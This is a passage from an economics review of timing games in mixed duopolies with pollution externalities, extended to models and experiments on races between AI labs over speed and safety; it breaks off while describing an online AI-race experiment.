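Both firms again prefer to move early. The public firm again produces more when it leads, 1/7 instead of 1/10, and welfare rises. But total damage also rises, by about 7 percent, because the private firm cuts only a third of a unit for each unit the public firm adds.

Welfare rises because the public firm can make the same harmful product more cheaply. In simultaneous play, its last unit costs 0.10 to make, while the private firm's costs 0.30. Buyers value the extra output at 0.0167, damage rises by 0.0143 and production costs rise by 0.0010, which leaves a gain of 0.0014. A public firm that cared only about damage would produce nothing. The private firm would then expand its output to 1/3 and damage would fall to 0.1667, but welfare would be only 0.0556.

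If the rival cuts its output by r units for each unit the leader adds, total damage falls only if a unit of the leader's output does less than r times as much damage as a unit of the rival's. In this market r is a third, so the public firm's units must be less than a third as harmful as the rival's. With constant unit costs r is a half, so they need only be less than half as harmful.

The thresholds for the timing game are somewhat higher than when only private output is harmful:

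| Equilibrium | Only private output harmful | Both outputs equally harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Either firm leads | Damage below 0.1625 | Damage below 0.194 |
| Public leadership only | 0.1625 to 0.2 | 0.194 to 0.25 |
| Simultaneous play | Above 0.2 | Above 0.25 |

The public firm produces less when its own units are harmful. This raises the price, so buyers value the private firm's last unit more highly, and that unit must do more damage before it becomes a net loss to society.

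### Prices, quantities and pollution taxes

Matsumura and Ogawa (2017), in *Endogenous Timing in Mixed Duopolies With Externality*, find the same change in a mixed duopoly with pollution. When the damage is significant, firms that set quantities move simultaneously and firms that set prices move sequentially, just as two private firms would. Unless the damage is slight, public leadership gives higher welfare than private leadership and is the more robust equilibrium.

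Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's classification explains why the mixed duopoly comes to resemble a private one. When the damage is large enough, each firm loses when the other produces more and gains when the other charges more, as two private firms do. The price result also fits Haraguchi and Matsumura's, in which the firms move in sequence once the social cost of a unit from the private firm exceeds the firm's own cost by a large enough margin.

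#### How a tax can bring back the follower

Matsumura and Ogawa report that an optimal environmental tax reverses the welfare ranking when firms set quantities. Welfare is then highest when the private firm moves first, and this order of moves is an equilibrium.

The quadratic-cost market shows how a tax can do this. Let only private output be harmful, with damage of 0.3 per unit. Without a tax, both firms move early. Now tax the private firm 0.3 for each unit, so that it pays for all the damage. (The optimal tax would be different, because the private firm also restricts its output to keep the price up.) The outcomes become:

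| Order | Private output | Welfare | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.080 | 0.2612 | 0.0096 |
| Public leadership | 0.086 | 0.2614 | 0.0110 |
| Private leadership | 0.100 | 0.2625 | 0.0100 |

Both sequential orders are equilibria again, and welfare is highest when the public firm follows. The taxed firm makes only units that buyers value above their full cost, including the damage. It stops before buyers' value falls to that cost, so the public firm again wants it to produce a little more. When the public firm wants its rival to produce less, the reason is therefore damage that the rival does not pay for.

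#### A tax when firms set prices

*Endogenous timing in private and mixed duopolies with emission taxes* (Lee and Xu, 2017) studies price competition between two firms that pollute and can pay to clean up. A firm's emissions are its output minus the pollution it removes, called abatement. Production and abatement each cost half the square of their amount. The government sets the emission tax at the rate that maximizes welfare given the order in which the firms move.

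Demand is as in the earlier examples with differentiated products, with A as the intercept and b as the differentiation parameter. With A = 10, b = 0.5 and damage of 1 per unit of emissions, the formulas give:

| Order | Tax rate | Damage | Welfare | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private leadership | 0.24 | 4.65 | 31.84 | 10.96 |
| Simultaneous play | 0.39 | 4.88 | 32.57 | 10.43 |
| Public leadership | 0.44 | 5.03 | 32.64 | 9.98 |

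Both firms move early here, as they do without pollution. Public leadership has the highest welfare and also the highest damage. Lee and Xu prove this ranking for their model in general. The reason differs from the one in the quantity example. In simultaneous play, buyers value the private firm's last unit at about 1.55 more than its full cost, including damage. The public leader therefore cuts its own price from 5.17 to 4.94 to bring down the private price and raise private output. Total output rises, and so do emissions, despite the higher tax.

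Lee and Xu also let the public firm's managers give environmental damage more or less weight than it has in welfare. In this example, public leadership causes more damage than simultaneous play unless the managers give damage more than about 1.7 times its weight in welfare.

Lee and Xu find that public leadership becomes the only equilibrium when damage is high enough. For b = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.53 times A, or 5.3 in the example. This result needs caution because, under public leadership, the formulas make total emissions negative once damage passes about 0.28 times A, so the firms remove more pollution than they produce. The emission tax then becomes a payment to the private firm. The private firm accepts the follower's role because the tax rate is highest when the public firm leads, even though the public leader still undercuts it. The same problem arises whether the products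 are almost unrelated or almost identical. Where abatement cannot exceed a firm's own emissions, the result is poor evidence that damage makes a private firm willing to follow.

The tax can also penalize the private firm for leading. In a numerical example with quantity competition, Lee and Xu find that private leadership gives the highest welfare but public leadership is the only equilibrium. The government taxes emissions more heavily when the private firm leads, so the firm earns less by leading than by moving simultaneously, which could not happen if the tax were the same in both cases. Matsumura and Ogawa find the same welfare ranking, but private leadership is an equilibrium in their model, so whether a tax makes the public firm follow depends on the details of the model.

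#### The order in which governments act

Strandholm, Espinola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia (2024), in *Asymmetric regulators in polluting mixed oligopolies*, study the order of moves between two government bodies. One decides how far to privatize the public firm and the other sets environmental policy, and they may give pollution different weights. Privatization affects equilibrium output only if environmental policy is set first. The second-mover advantage in their model therefore belongs to a government agency and is not evidence that a public firm should wait for a private one.

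### A rule for what a leader should do

The examples follow one rule. Write x for the leader's action, y for its rival's, and V(x, y) for whatever the leader wants to maximize. The rival responds according to its reaction function, y = R(x). If the leader raises x slightly, its objective changes at the rate

dV/dx = ∂V/∂x + (∂V/∂y) × R′(x).

The first term is the direct effect of the leader's own action, including any damage it does. In simultaneous play this term is zero, because x is already the best answer to y. Only the second term remains, so the leader should move in the direction given by the sign of

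(effect of the rival's action on the leader's objective) × (rival's response to more of the leader's action).

The leader does more than in simultaneous play if the product is positive and less if it is negative. The calculation describes a small step away from simultaneous play, but it also gives the direction of the leader's best choice if V has a single peak along the rival's reaction function, as it does in the quadratic examples.

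The rule produces four cases for a public leader. The last column's application of these cases to AI labs is an inference, since none of the pollution models describes AI development.

| Effect of the rival's action on welfare | Rival's response to more from the leader | What the leader does | Market example | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Does less | Less | Harmless output | Safety effort that rivals cut back when a leader does it for them |
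| Good | Does more | More | Prices, when the private firm charges too little | Safety effort that rivals match |
| Bad | Does less | More | Output with heavy damage | Hazardous capability that rivals abandon when a leader gets ahead |
| Bad | Does more | Less | Prices, when the private firm charges too much | Hazardous capability that rivals speed up to match |

To decide whether the firm should lead at all, one also has to apply the rule to the rival as leader. In the harmful-output example, public output hurts the private firm, and the public firm cuts its output when the private firm expands. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive. A private leader therefore expands its harmful output, and the public firm should avoid following it. The private firm, however, would not accept the follower's role in this example.

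#### What the AI readings assume

Safety effort appears in two rows because rivals could respond to it by doing either less or more themselves. If a lab publishes safety methods that others can use, its rivals may spend less on their own. The first row applies only if the rivals' own work is valuable and they treat the leader's work as a replacement for it. The leader would then hold back some effort so that rivals do more, although this could be a poor choice if its methods are much better than theirs. The second row requires that rivals be under some pressure to keep up, for example from customers or regulators who come to expect the leader's standard from everyone.

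The case for building hazardous capability in order to displace a less careful rival belongs in the third row. It requires the rival to slow down when it falls behind, perhaps because it loses customers or investors, and the leader's systems to be much less hazardous than the ones they displace. If the rival gave up a third of a unit of capability for each unit the leader added, as in the quadratic market, each unit of the leader's capability would have to be less than a third as hazardous as a unit of the rival's. The case is weaker if the leader's advances also help the rival catch up.

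In the fourth row, a safety-motivated lab should develop hazardous capability more slowly than it would if it took its rivals' pace as given. This works only if rivals can see the restraint, expect it to last, and slow down in response instead of taking the lead. Rivals may not believe a lab's promise to go slowly if it could speed up later, just as Matsumura's public firm could not commit to low output when it was free to produce more in the next period.

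All of these readings also treat hazard as proportional to activity. If most of the danger comes from the first system to reach some level of capability, displacing part of a rival's output could do little good, and the outcome depends on which lab gets there first, how soon, and with what precautions. Models of research races address that situation more directly than pollution models do.

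## Models of research races, including races between AI labs

The firms in the models so far choose how much of an existing product to make or what to charge for it. AI labs compete largely through research, which differs from output because findings can leak to a rival and being first can be worth much more than being second.

### Research that leaks to a rival

In *Endogenous Timing of R&D Decisions and Privatization Policy with Research Spillovers*, Lee and Muminov (2020) study spillovers in a mixed duopoly of one public and one private firm. The firms choose their research budgets in an observable delay game, then set their outputs simultaneously. Doing x units of research costs a firm x² and lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover rate β runs from 0, where findings stay secret, to 1, where the rival's unit cost falls as much as that of the firm that paid for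 the research.

A rival's research therefore makes the rival a stronger competitor but also lowers the firm's own costs. With two private firms, if β is below 0.25, the competitive effect is larger and the firms invest simultaneously. If β is above 0.25, the cost saving is larger, each firm does more research when the other does, and they invest in sequence.

With a public firm in the market, Lee and Muminov find that the firms never invest simultaneously, but the spillover rate determines which of them can lead. Solving their model gives these ranges:

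| Spillover rate | Public firm's response to more private research | Private firm's response to more public research | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.165 | Does less | Does less | Either firm leads |
| 0.165 to 0.333 | Does more | Does less | Public leadership only |
| Above 0.333 | Does more | Does more | Either firm leads |

In the middle range, the public firm's research still costs the private firm more in lost sales than it saves the private firm in production costs. If the private firm led, it would therefore cut its own research to get the public firm to cut too. That would lower welfare, so the public firm refuses to follow. If the public firm led, it would do slightly less research than if both firms moved at once, to get the private firm to do more, and the private firm would welcome this.

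Lee and Muminov contrast this result with Pal's and with other findings that favour private leadership. The amounts at stake are very small, however. These are the changes in welfare compared with simultaneous investment:

| Spillover rate | Public firm leads | Private firm leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0005% | +0.04% |
| 0.25 | +0.0003% | −0.02% |
| 1 | +0.12% | +4.5% |

The order of moves matters much more when each firm's research leaks fully to the other, and in that case the public firm should follow. A private leader does about 36 percent more research than it would if both firms moved at the same time, because it knows that the public firm will respond with more research of its own, which lowers both firms' costs. The private firm would still rather follow, but private leadership is the risk-dominant order because the product of the two firms' losses from deviating is about eight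 times as large as under public leadership.

In this model research only lowers costs. It has no finish line, and it endangers nobody.

### A prize for speed and a shared danger

Formal work on AI races usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model. In the model, several developers each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A higher level makes disaster less likely if that developer wins, but it slows the developer down. Each developer's score depends on its capability and safety level, and the highest score wins the race. Any developer can therefore improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

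In the model, each developer decides once, without responding to the others. The model shows why competition reduces safety, but it can't be used to compare leading with following. That comparison requires a model in which labs can see each other's progress and react to it.

### Pacing from the front

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a working paper from September, model two labs that can change speed at any time. Their model has four parts:

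- **Capability.** Each lab develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more advanced lab sets the frontier.
- **Safety threshold.** This is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than a lab's full speed.
- **Hazard.** There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard, or rate at which it strikes, may rise as the frontier pulls further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both labs' profits.
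- **Profit.** A lab's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both labs always develop at full speed, with a strategy they call pacing. A pacing lab races to catch up whenever it is behind. If it is ahead, it slows down or pauses while the follower catches up, unless the safety threshold is too far behind. Once the labs are level at the threshold, both advance at speed g, so the frontier never passes the threshold.

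#### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ per year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Two level labs at the threshold can race, in which case their profits grow at rate α − β but may end at any time. If they discount the future at rate r, each lab's expected profits are worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

times its current yearly profit. If they pace instead, profits grow more slowly but face no risk, and are worth

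1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the growth both labs give up by slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing is an equilibrium under the same condition. If the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does.

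Let g be 0.5, α be 0.5 and β be 0.3. Then α − β is 0.2 and the cutoff is 0.1, which corresponds to about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing. With a discount rate of 0.25, the formulas give:

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

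Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 here. The two cutoffs differ because a lab that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. If both slow down, each loses less profit to the other's progress. Between 0.1 and 0.25, both labs would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race forever.

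One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with different numbers, shows how much that expectation matters. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. Its payoff is 0.345 if it races at once. If it slows down until the rival draws level, its payoff is 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, while Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. In this example, slowing down is better for the leader than racing at once only if the rival also paces after catching up.

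Pacing also becomes harder the further the labs have gone past the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger from systems that already exist, so the labs bear that risk while they wait for safety work to catch up. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two labs level with each other would wait if catching up took less than about 15 months and keep racing if it took longer.

Faster safety progress lowers the cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the same example, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.04 instead of 0.1. The model takes g as given, but this suggests a lab can make restraint easier for everyone by speeding up safety research. Faster safety progress does not ensure restraint, though, because Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as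 fast as a racing lab.

#### What only the leader can do

The hazard depends on how advanced the frontier technology is, so only the more advanced lab can lower it by slowing down. A follower that slows down loses profit without making anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh add that a follower's slowdown makes pausing less attractive to the leader.

Against a rival that never slows down, a leader can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead, because the frontier can never be lower than the rival's capability. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and half a year of full-speed development ahead of a rival that always races. With g at 0.5, the leader can hold the frontier at the threshold for one year before the rival catches up. The frontier is then half a year behind where it would have been if the leader had raced.

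If the labs are level, neither can slow the frontier alone, because a lab that pauses makes its rival the leader. Pausing can still protect the lab that does it, since the new leader would also lose everything in a disaster and may choose to wait for safety. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to calculate a minimum payoff that each lab can count on in any equilibrium. The argument gives some support for pausing, but only if the rival sees the danger clearly and is able to wait.

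In this model, a follower's race to catch up adds no danger until it passes the leader, so a safety-motivated lab that starts behind should catch up quickly and then pace. That advice depends on the assumption that a follower's development is harmless, which would be wrong if labs that fall behind cut corners, as people did in the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

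#### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each lab can see how capable the other's systems are. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay L between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot observe it. A lab that stops pacing can race undetected for a period L. By the time the rival responds, the lab that broke away is ahead by L(1 − g), and it keeps that lead if both labs race from then on.

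The longer the delay, the more a lab gains by cheating. With the numbers above, their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can still hold:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | About 5 months |
| 0.12 | About 11 months |
| 0.15 | About 28 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

When the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing, even a short period of secrecy can undo the pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

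This version of the model assumes that a system creates neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. If systems can cause a disaster during internal use, secrecy also hides part of the danger.

### One lab's restraint against two rivals

In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan estimates how much one lab can achieve by holding back. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps to that share. Computing power doubles every six months.

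In a model of three competing labs, each month by which a lab arrives ahead of a rival raises its odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by about 8 percent. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make each new system safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, and each lab contributes a third of the total hazard when they all develop at the same speed.

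Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs and maximizes their combined payoff:

| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

Under the common rule, only 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power goes to research, so research nearly halts at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more computing power than the lab had in total at the start.

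The labs race mainly because each risks losing the prize if it slows down. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the industry-wide reduction is at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 compensates for receiving profits later, 0.005 arises because the lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.075 comes from the risk of losing the prize.

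#### When one lab slows down

Gan then fixes one lab's research share at a lower level and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, all labs at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one lab adopts the research share from the common rule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan puts this at 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab's own caution. If its rivals had kept their research shares at 50 percent, the probability would have been about 61 percent, so their response accounts for about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

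This is the closest any of these race models comes to public leadership. Gan sets the restrained lab's speed directly, so the result does not depend on why the lab holds back and also applies to a lab motivated by safety.

At 0.06 percent, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and under Gan's formulas its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. A profit-seeking lab would abandon the pledge, and a safety-motivated lab that needs revenue might not survive long enough to keep it.

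Restraint can also make rivals speed up. When one lab slows slightly, the others have a better chance of winning. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, but a further head start is also worth more to them while their chances are below one half. Gan shows that rivals slow down if the prize, divided by the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. With two labs they always slow down. With three labs the ratio must exceed 3. It equals 3 in the example, so a very small change by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs and the same ratio, rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

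Fudenberg and Koh's model would give a less favourable answer for a lab that starts level with racing rivals. The hazard there comes only from the frontier, so holding back would not reduce it unless the rival slowed down too. In Gan's model, every lab's development adds danger, so restraint helps even if rivals ignore it. How much a safety-motivated lab achieves by falling behind therefore depends on whether a catastrophe could start at any advanced lab or only at the most advanced one.

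#### More labs, better safety methods and shared findings

A safety-motivated lab may have to decide whether to compete at the frontier at all. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to win the prize from. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find a related effect in a model where developers decide once and for all. According to Gan's summary, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

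The extra lab in Gan's comparison races like the others. A more cautious entrant would add less danger itself but could still make its rivals speed up, and that effect has to be weighed against the benefit of having a careful lab at the frontier.

Better safety methods lower the risk of catastrophe, but labs respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive at every lab, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the labs' original speed, but only to 66 percent once they sped up. A lab that gives away its safety methods should therefore expect less than the full reduction in risk.

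Sharing capability findings, by contrast, can remove the reward for speed. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Such complete sharing is the extreme form of Lee and Muminov's spillovers. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

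#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets how strongly the prize rewards speed to match that assumption. The model is therefore not evidence that labs would race this hard.

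Other inputs change the results considerably. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the possible reduction is about 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the assumed research share is not an equilibrium for any reward for speed.

The labs' payoff also leaves out consumers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The common rule is therefore best for the labs, but a welfare-maximizing regulator might choose a different pace.

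### When safety work comes in sequence

Labs also depend on other companies to adapt their systems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The generalist invests in safety first, and the specialist can add to that investment but not reduce it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

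In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety required | Added by generalist | Added by specialist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
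| 0.5 from the generalist, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Requiring the final product to have a safety level of at least 0.49 makes it less safe, even though it would have exceeded that level without the rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it contributes nothing to safety and leaves the specialist with the whole cost. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety.

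Requiring both companies to invest more in safety can reduce risk and leave both better off. Each gains from the other's investment but would not invest that much voluntarily. The requirement lets each company count on the other to invest, which it could not do if the other had only promised to.

The example shows a disadvantage of following, although it does not describe a race, since these companies are partners in one product. A first mover may do less to make the product safe if it can count on a later company to do so. Similarly, a safety-motivated lab that waits and fixes the problems others create could weaken their reason to avoid those problems, especially if the lab bears the cost of fixing them.

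### What changes if one lab is not seeking profit

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms in their model also counted the losses a disaster would cause society. This does not show what happens when only one firm counts those losses.

Their argument implies that one safety-motivated lab cannot keep both labs pacing if the hazard is too low to restrain its profit-seeking rival. When the two labs are level, the rival can always race, and below the lower cutoff it gains more from racing than from permanent pacing, whatever the other lab values or does.

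A lab that counts wider losses could make more difference between the two cutoffs. When ahead, it would be willing to slow down at a lower hazard than a profit-seeking lab would, even if it expected its rival to keep racing. Mutual racing might then no longer be stable. The game would have to be solved again to determine whether the rival would slow down too or use the opportunity to take the lead.

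Some race models include players that behave differently from the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), some players always follow safety precautions and others never do. If ignoring precautions makes development s times as fast, an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes s/(s + 1) of the benefit in each round, or three quarters when s is 3, unless someone exposes it. But a player that is always safe follows a fixed rule and does not weigh how its choices affect its rivals, so the model cannot be used to determine whether such a player should lead or respond.

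The choice of timing is also missing. Gan lets a restrained lab commit first but does not consider the reverse, where the profit-seeking labs commit to their speeds first, knowing that a safety-motivated lab will respond. That reversal accounts for most of the welfare gain in Pal's mixed duopoly, but it could have a very different effect in a race. Under the four-case rule for leaders, a profit-seeking leader would speed up if it expected the cautious lab to give way, and faster development may be what the cautious lab wants to prevent.

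The direct counterpart of a mixed duopoly would be a model of a race between a welfare-maximizing lab and a profit-seeking one in which both choose when to commit. There may be no such model yet. Without one, researchers cannot apply to AI labs the finding that a public firm tends to follow, or conclude that a safety-motivated lab has to lead.

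## Laboratory experiments on timing and on racing

In the models discussed so far, firms work out the outcome of each order of moves and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying participants to play the roles of the two firms. The participants often chose a different order from the one theory predicts, and those who tried to lead seldom gained much from it.

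### Followers who resist a leader

In *To commit or not to commit*, a 1999 working paper that became a journal article in 2002, Huck, Müller and Normann had 70 students in Berlin play the action commitment game. In this game, a firm that commits early does not know whether its rival has done so too. The market was the first example from the opening section, in which each firm makes 8 units in simultaneous play. Thirty students played 30 rounds and could choose any whole number of units from 3 to 15. The other 40 played 10 rounds and could choose only 6, 8 or 12. Everyone faced a randomly drawn partner each round.

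In the equilibria that theory favours, one firm commits to 12 units and earns 72, while the other waits, makes 6 and earns 36. The working paper reports these results:

| | Outputs from 3 to 15 | Outputs of 6, 8 or 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to move early | 61% | 34% |
| Markets with a Stackelberg leader and a follower playing its best response | 5.4% | 5% |
| Markets in which both firms made 8 | 14.4% | 45% |
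| Average profit from committing to 12 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Average profit from committing to 8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Average profit from waiting | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Committing to 12 units paid badly, partly because followers punished it. In the version with three outputs, 27 players committed to 12 and met a rival who had waited. Ten of these rivals made 6 units, their most profitable response, but 14 made 8 and three made 12. A follower who made 8 instead of 6 gave up 4 in profit and reduced the leader's profit by 24.

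As followers gained experience, they punished such leaders more often, from 6 of 12 in the first five rounds to 11 of 15 in the last five. In the longer version, a follower's best response falls by half a unit for each unit the leader adds, but by the second half followers were producing about 0.44 units more for each extra unit from the leader. Huck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of earning less than the other player, with followers rewarding leaders who held back and punishing those who took a large share.

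In the longer version, leadership also failed in 48 of the 445 markets because both players tried to lead, one committing to a leader's output and the other to at least 8 units. Followers punished leaders in another 43 markets, and leadership worked as predicted in 24.

### Waiting when theory says to move early

The observable delay game should be easier to play, because two private quantity-setters have a single equilibrium, in which both move early and earn the same. Fonseca and colleagues tested it with 70 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, using the same market for 30 rounds. Fifty of them changed partners every round, and 20 kept the same partner throughout. These are the percentages of choices to move early, which theory puts at 100:

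| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each round | 57 | 69 | 72 |
| Same partner throughout | 50 | 51 | 53 |

In the longer version of the Berlin experiment, the corresponding percentages were 56, 65 and 62. Participants therefore behaved much the same in two games where theory predicts opposite outcomes.

One reason is that leading and following did not pay what theory says they should. In the last ten rounds with changing partners, leaders made 9.3 units on average and followers made 9.0, instead of 12 and 6. If every firm had produced the average output for its position, its profit would have been:

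| | Rival early | Rival late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm early** | 57 | 53 |
| **Firm late** | 51 | 60 |

(Actual profits were lower because outputs varied around the averages.) With these payoffs, a firm does best to move at the same time as its rival, whether early or late. Fonseca and colleagues make a similar point in the published article, comparing the game people actually played to a coordination game with two symmetric equilibria.

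Since most rivals moved early, waiting was still a mistake, but participants who waited lost far less than the 28 points predicted by theory. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that some people like to postpone decisions, perhaps to find out what the other player does. Participants who kept the same partner had a further reason to wait, because some pairs held output down together. In the last ten rounds with the same partner, late movers earned 60.3 on average and early movers 50.3.

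### What the results suggest about a mixed duopoly

All of these participants earned money from their own firm's profit, so neither experiment tests how a welfare-maximizing firm would behave or how people would respond to one. Even experimental work on commitment by private firms was "still scarce", according to Hörtnagl (2019) in *Competing for market shares*.

The results suggest where the mixed duopoly models might be fragile. In the constant-cost example of Pal's model, the private leader makes 9 units, the public follower makes none, and the leader earns 9. If the public firm made one unit anyway, the price would fall to zero and the leader would earn nothing, while welfare would drop only from 49.5 to 49. A follower who resented the leader's success could therefore punish the leader with little loss of welfare. But someone paid according to welfare might not resent that success, since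 the leader's profit is part of welfare.

When two private firms compete, the leader gains at the follower's expense. In Pal's model, however, the private follower's profit rises from 1 to 4 when the public firm leads, so the follower has less reason to object. The aversion to unequal profits seen in Berlin might therefore do less to prevent sequential play in a mixed duopoly.

The timing results mildly favour private leadership. In the same example, the private firm should move early if it thinks the public firm is more than about 27 percent likely to wait. The Royal Holloway participants waited at least 28 percent of the time, even though waiting was against their interest. A public firm has a good reason to wait, so it might wait more often.

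### A rival that reasons only a few steps ahead

Players may also miss an equilibrium because they do not think far enough ahead. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) apply this idea to the Berlin experiment, using a model in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. With realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out the Stackelberg equilibria, and early movers can commit to outputs between 8 and 12, as many participants did.

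Yi and Wei (2024), in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, study how limited reasoning affects a welfare-maximizing firm, which they call the planner. In their theoretical model, the firms move simultaneously. A level-0 firm picks an output without thinking about its rival. A level-1 firm plays its best response to a level-0 rival, a level-2 firm to a level-1 rival, and so on. As the levels rise, outputs approach the equilibrium.

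In their numerical example, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs either firm 0.25, so the best total output is 0.75. Suppose the planner can make at most 0.70 and its private rival reasons at level 1. The rival expects the planner to make 0.35, half its capacity, and therefore produces 0.20. The formulas give these results:

| Planner's reasoning | Planner's output | Total output | Welfare |
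|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.266 |
| Level 2 | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.281 |
| Level 4 | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.276 |
| Equilibrium | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.270 |

The planner does best when it reasons exactly one level above its rival, because that is the only level at which it predicts the rival's output correctly. A planner that expects equilibrium play thinks the rival will make only 0.025, so it produces too much. Yi and Wei prove that one level above is always at least as good as any other level, though several levels can tie when the planner's capacity is small.

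A planner that does not know its rival's level can choose the output with the highest worst-case welfare. This is its level-2 output, whatever the parameter values. In the example, that output guarantees welfare of at least 0.266, while the equilibrium output could leave welfare as low as 0.228.

This points to an advantage of following that equilibrium models leave out. A planner that moves second can see what its rival has produced, so it does not have to guess how the rival reasons. But this only helps the planner choose the right response. If the rival's output does damage, a planner that waits must still accept whatever the rival chose.

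### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests behaviour in a race instead of a market. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired participants as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both companies chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

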